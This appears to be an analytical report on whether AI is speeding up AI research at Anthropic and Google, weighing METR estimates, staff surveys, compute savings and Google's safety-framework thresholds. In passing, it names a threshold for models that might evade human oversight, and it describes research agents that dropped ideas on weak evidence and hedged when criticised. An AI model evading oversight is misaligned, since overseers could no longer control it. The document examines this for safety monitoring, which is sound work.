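Anthropic has probably accelerated more than Google, because the confidence interval for its speedup stays well above 1 and its staff had stronger models. The size of the gap is unclear, because the estimates of 2 and 1.3 come from two methods that would give different answers even for the same laboratory.

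### Cotra's case for dramatic acceleration

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace means Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to Google's framework. Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

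She then works out how much AI must be helping the researchers themselves. Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If compute supplies a third of it and keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve x times as fast, where

1/3 + (2/3)x = 2, so x = 2.5.

If compute accounts for half, x is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

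Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research output grows with the square root of both labour and experiment compute. With the same experiment compute, AI must therefore multiply labour by 4 to 9 to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, although METR gave the polls little weight.

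Her larger claim is that this could compound, with better models further speeding up the researchers who build the next ones. She writes that the trend, extended naively, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding.

The squaring makes her estimate very sensitive to METR's. Under the same formula, AI must multiply labour by a little over 2 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, and by between 16 and 25 if it is 3 times as fast. Both ends of METR's range are therefore compatible with a "doubling", even though AI would add far more to a laboratory's labour at the high end.

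OpenAI's staff survey suggests a smaller effect, at least at that company. Researchers there said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If the remaining 60% of a team with agents is worth the whole team without them, agents multiply labour by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and people may value their colleagues for more than their output. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, which suggests a larger effect.

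### Naam's case from everyday tasks

Ramez Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, agents doing real work can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his corrections, and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks put the OpenAI figure 33 times higher. The task length in real work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied, so the gap between the two has been widening.

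He thinks benchmarks mislead because they favour tasks with clear answers. This objection also applies to METR's estimate for Anthropic, whose index concentrates on work that is easy to check. METR recognises the difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to announce that it is close to doubling its pace while withholding the best evidence.

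Naam concedes that exponential growth can close large gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take agents 20 months if task lengths doubled every four months. But he argues that real task lengths aren't growing that fast.

However, short tasks don't rule out a doubled pace of research. Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and AI can do that without working alone for hours. Naam also has no equivalent task data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

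His evidence is stronger against Cotra's forecast than against her description of the present. Progress can keep compounding as she describes only if AI takes over more of the work that people still direct and check, but OpenAI's agents still fail at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

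## How far the evidence places Google from its thresholds

The acceleration threshold is about the overall rate of AI progress, and the General Capability Index is the only figure Google has published that measures it. The other figures measure how much work AI did, how much faster a task went, or what resources AI saved. None of these can be related to the threshold without further information.

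### What each figure measures

| What it measures | Google's figures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | about 75% of new code; 11.9% of pull requests handled by agents alone | whether the work finished sooner |
| Task speed-up | 1.27 times in the 2024 trial; about 2 times in the ID migrations; 6.4 and 8 times in two model conversions | how much of research time such tasks take up |
| Resources saved | 1% of Gemini's training time; 0.7% of the fleet's computing; more than 300 TiB of memory | how much of the saving goes to AI research |
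| Progress as a whole | index rising 1.3 times as fast since April 2026, not statistically significant | whether the increase is real, and whether AI caused it |

Figures for work done by AI are the furthest from showing that Google has reached the acceleration threshold, even when the work is AI research. Manish Gupta, a senior director at Google DeepMind, said in an interview for *Indians involved in solving world's toughest problems* (Abrar, 2026) that teams there use agents to find gaps in Gemini's abilities, curate data and verify improvements. These tasks are much closer to AI research than most of Google's code is, but a list of them can't show how much sooner the next Gemini will arrive.

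Resource savings matter here only if they benefit AI research. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Argon helped cut the resources needed for quantum algorithms, in one example by 40% against a published baseline. That percentage is far larger than AlphaEvolve's 1%, but the savings don't make Gemini's training more efficient.

The automation threshold depends on whether AI can do a research team's entire job at a similar cost, so it requires different evidence. Figures for completed work are more useful here, as long as agents did the work without people. The most relevant evidence is the 11.9% of pull requests, Argon's success on about half of 74 research-engineering tasks, and the interviews about what people at Google DeepMind still have to do.

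### Converting savings into days of progress

One way to judge a saving in training time is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows between three and six times a year. This range is an assumption, as Google doesn't appear to publish its own rate. Cutting training time by 1% makes training 1 / 0.99, or about 1.0101, times as efficient. If efficiency normally grows g times a year, the saving is worth

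days = 365 × ln(1.0101) / ln(g)

which is 3.3 days when g is 3 and 2.0 days when g is 6. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini's training was therefore worth two or three days of progress, once.

The Borg scheduling rule recovers ordinary cores and memory, so its 0.7% saving doesn't fully apply to the chips that train Gemini. If it did, it would be worth between 1.4 and 2.3 days. Both savings are worth less when measured against growth in effective compute, which also counts additional chips. If Google's computing power quadrupled every year, effective compute would grow 12 to 24 times a year, and the 1% saving would be worth less than a day and a half.

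Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would take more than a hundred savings of this size a year. If efficiency would have tripled in a year without AI, AI would have to triple it again, which would take about 109 separate cuts of 1%. If efficiency would have grown sixfold, it would take about 178. That is two to three and a half cuts a week, each adding to the ones before. Google has published one for Gemini's training. It may have kept others secret, but even four a year would make algorithmic progress only about 2% to 4% faster.

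### How much research time AI would have to remove

Savings in people's time are harder to convert into an overall research speed-up, since outsiders don't know how Google's researchers spend their days. Doubling the speed of research means halving the time it takes. If coding made up 30% of that time, a figure chosen only for illustration, making it instant would leave the other 70% unchanged. By Amdahl's law, research could then go at most 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. If coding went 1.27 times as fast, as in the 2024 trial, research would go about 7% faster. A sixfold speed-up in coding, like the one Pichai claimed for a migration, would make research 33% faster.

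Waiting for computing power lowers these limits. Someone who codes for 30% of their working hours may also spend days waiting for free chips or for an experiment to finish, so coding takes up less than 30% of the time between an idea and its result. If w is the share of a project's time spent waiting, coding accounts for 0.3 × (1 − w) of the total.

| Share of project spent waiting for computing | Largest speed-up if coding is instant | Largest speed-up if all human work is instant |
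|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.43 | no limit |
| 20% | 1.32 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.14 | 1.67 |

In the last row, AI could do every human task in no time at all and the project still wouldn't go twice as fast.

The table understates the speed-up if researchers work on something else while they wait. It also assumes that AI can't shorten the wait. When waiting takes up 40% of a project, halving the wait makes the project 1.25 times as fast, slightly more than instant coding would. An AI that prevented failed runs could therefore be worth more to Google than one that wrote all its research code.

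Google has seen a similar bottleneck among scientists in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would mean doing the same work in about 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. They put most of the saved time into more research, but they also reported a backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check AI's output. The backlog was growing for nearly half of them, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with one of the study's leaders.

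The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and a biologist may be limited by laboratory work while an AI researcher is limited by access to TPUs. But in both fields, untested ideas pile up when they arrive faster than anyone can test them.

### Comparing 1.3 with "substantially"

The index ratio already describes the overall pace, but the current framework gives no number to compare it with. Google's last published example, from 2025, was a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The ratio of 1.3 is measured against a later baseline, which runs up to April 2026. If Google's pace before April was already 1.54 times its 2020–2024 pace, its pace since then is double the 2020–2024 pace (1.54 × 1.3 = 2). If its pace before April was the same as in 2020–2024, it is now 1.3 times that pace, less than a third of the way to a doubling.

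AI would also have to be the cause of the faster progress. If AI caused the whole increase since April, its additional help makes progress 1.3 times as fast. If it caused half of the increase, then without that help Google would have reached 1.15 times the old pace, so the help speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3 / 1.15, or about 1.13. Google attributes Argon's unusually high score to investment and computing power, which would put the factor closer to 1.

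In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several possible explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores with its Mythos model. Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals, increased its training compute unusually fast, found a way to teach models general agentic skills, or made its researchers much more productive with AI. Todd doubted the last explanation and thought one new model should hardly change anyone's estimate of the trend.

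The same alternative explanations apply to Google. Its coding tools were behind its rivals' in the spring, so part of Argon's gain may be Google catching up, which would raise Google's slope but not the whole field's. Better training in agentic skills could also raise many benchmark scores at once, even if AI gave Google's researchers no more help than before.

### The case that Google is well short

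The gap looks widest for automation. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and an agent has a 50% chance at each, about the same as Argon's success rate on Google's tasks. The agent would finish the project alone about once in a thousand attempts. To finish it half the time, it would need a 93% chance at each step. Agents can improve their odds by retrying, but only if they notice that something has gone wrong.

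Agents tested outside Google have also struggled with whole research projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test built on two unpublished AI papers. The researchers gave agents each paper's main question, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and six days. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

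Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, and the test predates Argon. Still, the agents failed mostly because of poor judgment, which fits what Google's senior staff said about the work people still do.

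On the looser reading of "any team", replacing a team that only tunes kernels might be enough. AlphaEvolve has already taken over much of such a team's trial and error, but not the rest of its work. Google hasn't published a comparison of the costs of agents and such a team, so outsiders can't check the threshold's cost condition.

Neither of the research thresholds is on Google's list of thresholds that Argon might be close to, which is further evidence that Argon is some distance from them. Zvi quotes a summary in which Google says it can't rule out that Argon, without countermeasures, is approaching its thresholds for cyber attacks, biological weapons information, and stealth and situational awareness. The last is a lower-level threshold for models that might evade human oversight. Because Google admitted uncertainty about these three, the omission of the research thresholds is more informative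 than a blanket assurance would be.

The everyday use of agents inside Google also suggests that the company is far from its thresholds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long. An engineer who wanted that reliability throughout an eight-hour job would have to divide it into more than 50 pieces, then describe and check each one.

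### The case that Google may be nearer

Small gains could matter a lot if each one speeds up the next. Newman and colleagues describe several ways this could go. In an "explosion", AI raises research productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then takes on more of the work until the boost is tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. A "fizzle" starts the same way, but each improvement yields too little to keep the process going. In their Amdahl's law model, the jobs that AI can't do hold back everything else. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain central even if progress is very rapid.

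A modest speed-up in 2026 is compatible with all of these paths, so the ratio of 1.3 can't show which one Google is on. The conversion into days shows that the published computing savings are too small to drive an explosion. If a strong feedback loop exists at Google, it must come mainly from the work agents do for researchers, about which Google has published much less.

The short period since April is a more serious problem. Suppose Google's pace stayed the same from April to July and doubled at the start of August. Its average pace over the six months to September would be (4 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 6, or 1.33 times the old one, which is close to what Google found, but Google would already be moving twice as fast as before. Another laboratory might get the same result with no acceleration, because it released one unusually good model in September. A full year of data would separate these cases,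 because the average would reach about 1.67 in the first and fall back towards 1 in the second.

The comparison could also be missing the newest models. Anthropic's internal models refute the argument that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Someone who looked only at the public models could make that argument, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Google was also testing a stronger model, Carbon, when it published its assessment of Argon.

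If every model comes out three months after Google's staff start using it, an index of released models shows any acceleration three months late. The index's slope is too low only if the delay is growing. This may have happened with Argon, which Pichai said took longer to release than Google's other models.

Google's safety rules could allow the same problem. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It runs checks at other stages "as appropriate", so the framework sets no date for assessing a model that only Google's staff use. Google also expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into people's workflows, not from a model alone. A test of Argon by itself could therefore miss much of the effect of thousands of agents working with Google's internal tools.

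The index ratio leaves out the help AI was already giving before April. If AI was making AI progress 10% faster then, as Pichai estimated for engineering in mid-2025, and also caused the whole increase since, its total contribution is 1.1 × 1.3, or 1.43. To have doubled the pace, AI would have needed to be adding 54% before April. Agents spread quickly at Google between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, so AI's contribution probably grew beyond 10%, but no published figure suggests that it reached 54%.

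Google relied on interviews with its own staff, which adds a different kind of uncertainty. METR (2026), reporting on its survey of AI use, considers the most severe weakness of surveys to be people's difficulty in answering complex quantitative questions accurately. METR asked separately about speed and the value of the work. Google's interviewees had a harder question because they had to judge a whole laboratory.

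In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of research accelerating substantially. The same objection applies to Google's finding that humans remain involved. That finding is good evidence against full automation, but people can direct every project and still work much faster than they used to.

Informed outsiders have also guessed too low before. Zvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR then saw Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Google's staff are in a different position because they can see their own company's data. But 1.3 shouldn't seem more credible for Google just because it matches what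 outsiders would have guessed.

### Measurements that would show a crossing

Several measurements would help show whether Google has crossed either threshold. It doesn't appear to have published those marked "no" below.

| Measurement | What it would show | Published by Google |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index over at least a year, including internal models, against a fixed early baseline | whether the pace has risen | partly, as two slopes with only six months after April 2026 |
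| Computing needed to reach the same training result, year by year | whether algorithms are improving faster | no |
| Computing and staff devoted to AI research | how much of any increase has other causes | no, only company-wide spending |
| Similar research teams with and without the newest agents | whether AI speeds up research | no, only a trial of one coding task in 2024 |
| Length of real tasks that agents complete, month by month | how quickly agents are taking over larger jobs | for one period only |
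| Whole research projects done by agents, with their cost | whether Google has reached the automation threshold | no |

The amount of computing needed to reach a given training result is an especially useful measure of algorithmic efficiency because buying more chips doesn't change it. If a laboratory needed 100 units of computing one year, 33 the next and 5 the year after, its algorithms became about three times as efficient over the first year and more than six times as efficient over the second. Newman and colleagues list this measure among the indicators that are both valuable and relatively easy to collect, and say that some companies have begun to track it. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI, so that would have to be estimated from another source, such as the comparison between teams.

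They also suggest tracking how a company divides its computing between experiments that AI designed and experiments that people designed. A laboratory short of chips wouldn't give many to agents whose judgment it didn't trust, so a large shift toward AI-designed experiments would be good evidence that agents had started to choose research as well as carry it out. They also propose counting the improvements for which AI would deserve to be named first author, which Google could have done for Argon.

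For the automation threshold, benchmarks should give earlier warning than records of use, because a model can usually do a job before a company relies on it. But Newman and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or setting a laboratory's strategy. They warn that evidence about these abilities may appear only shortly before full automation. Google's 74 tasks test research engineering, so even a perfect score would leave the hardest part of the threshold untested.

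In January 2026, Newman and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI did little to make such indicators public. Google's framework also doesn't guarantee that the public would be told if a model crossed a threshold. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities.
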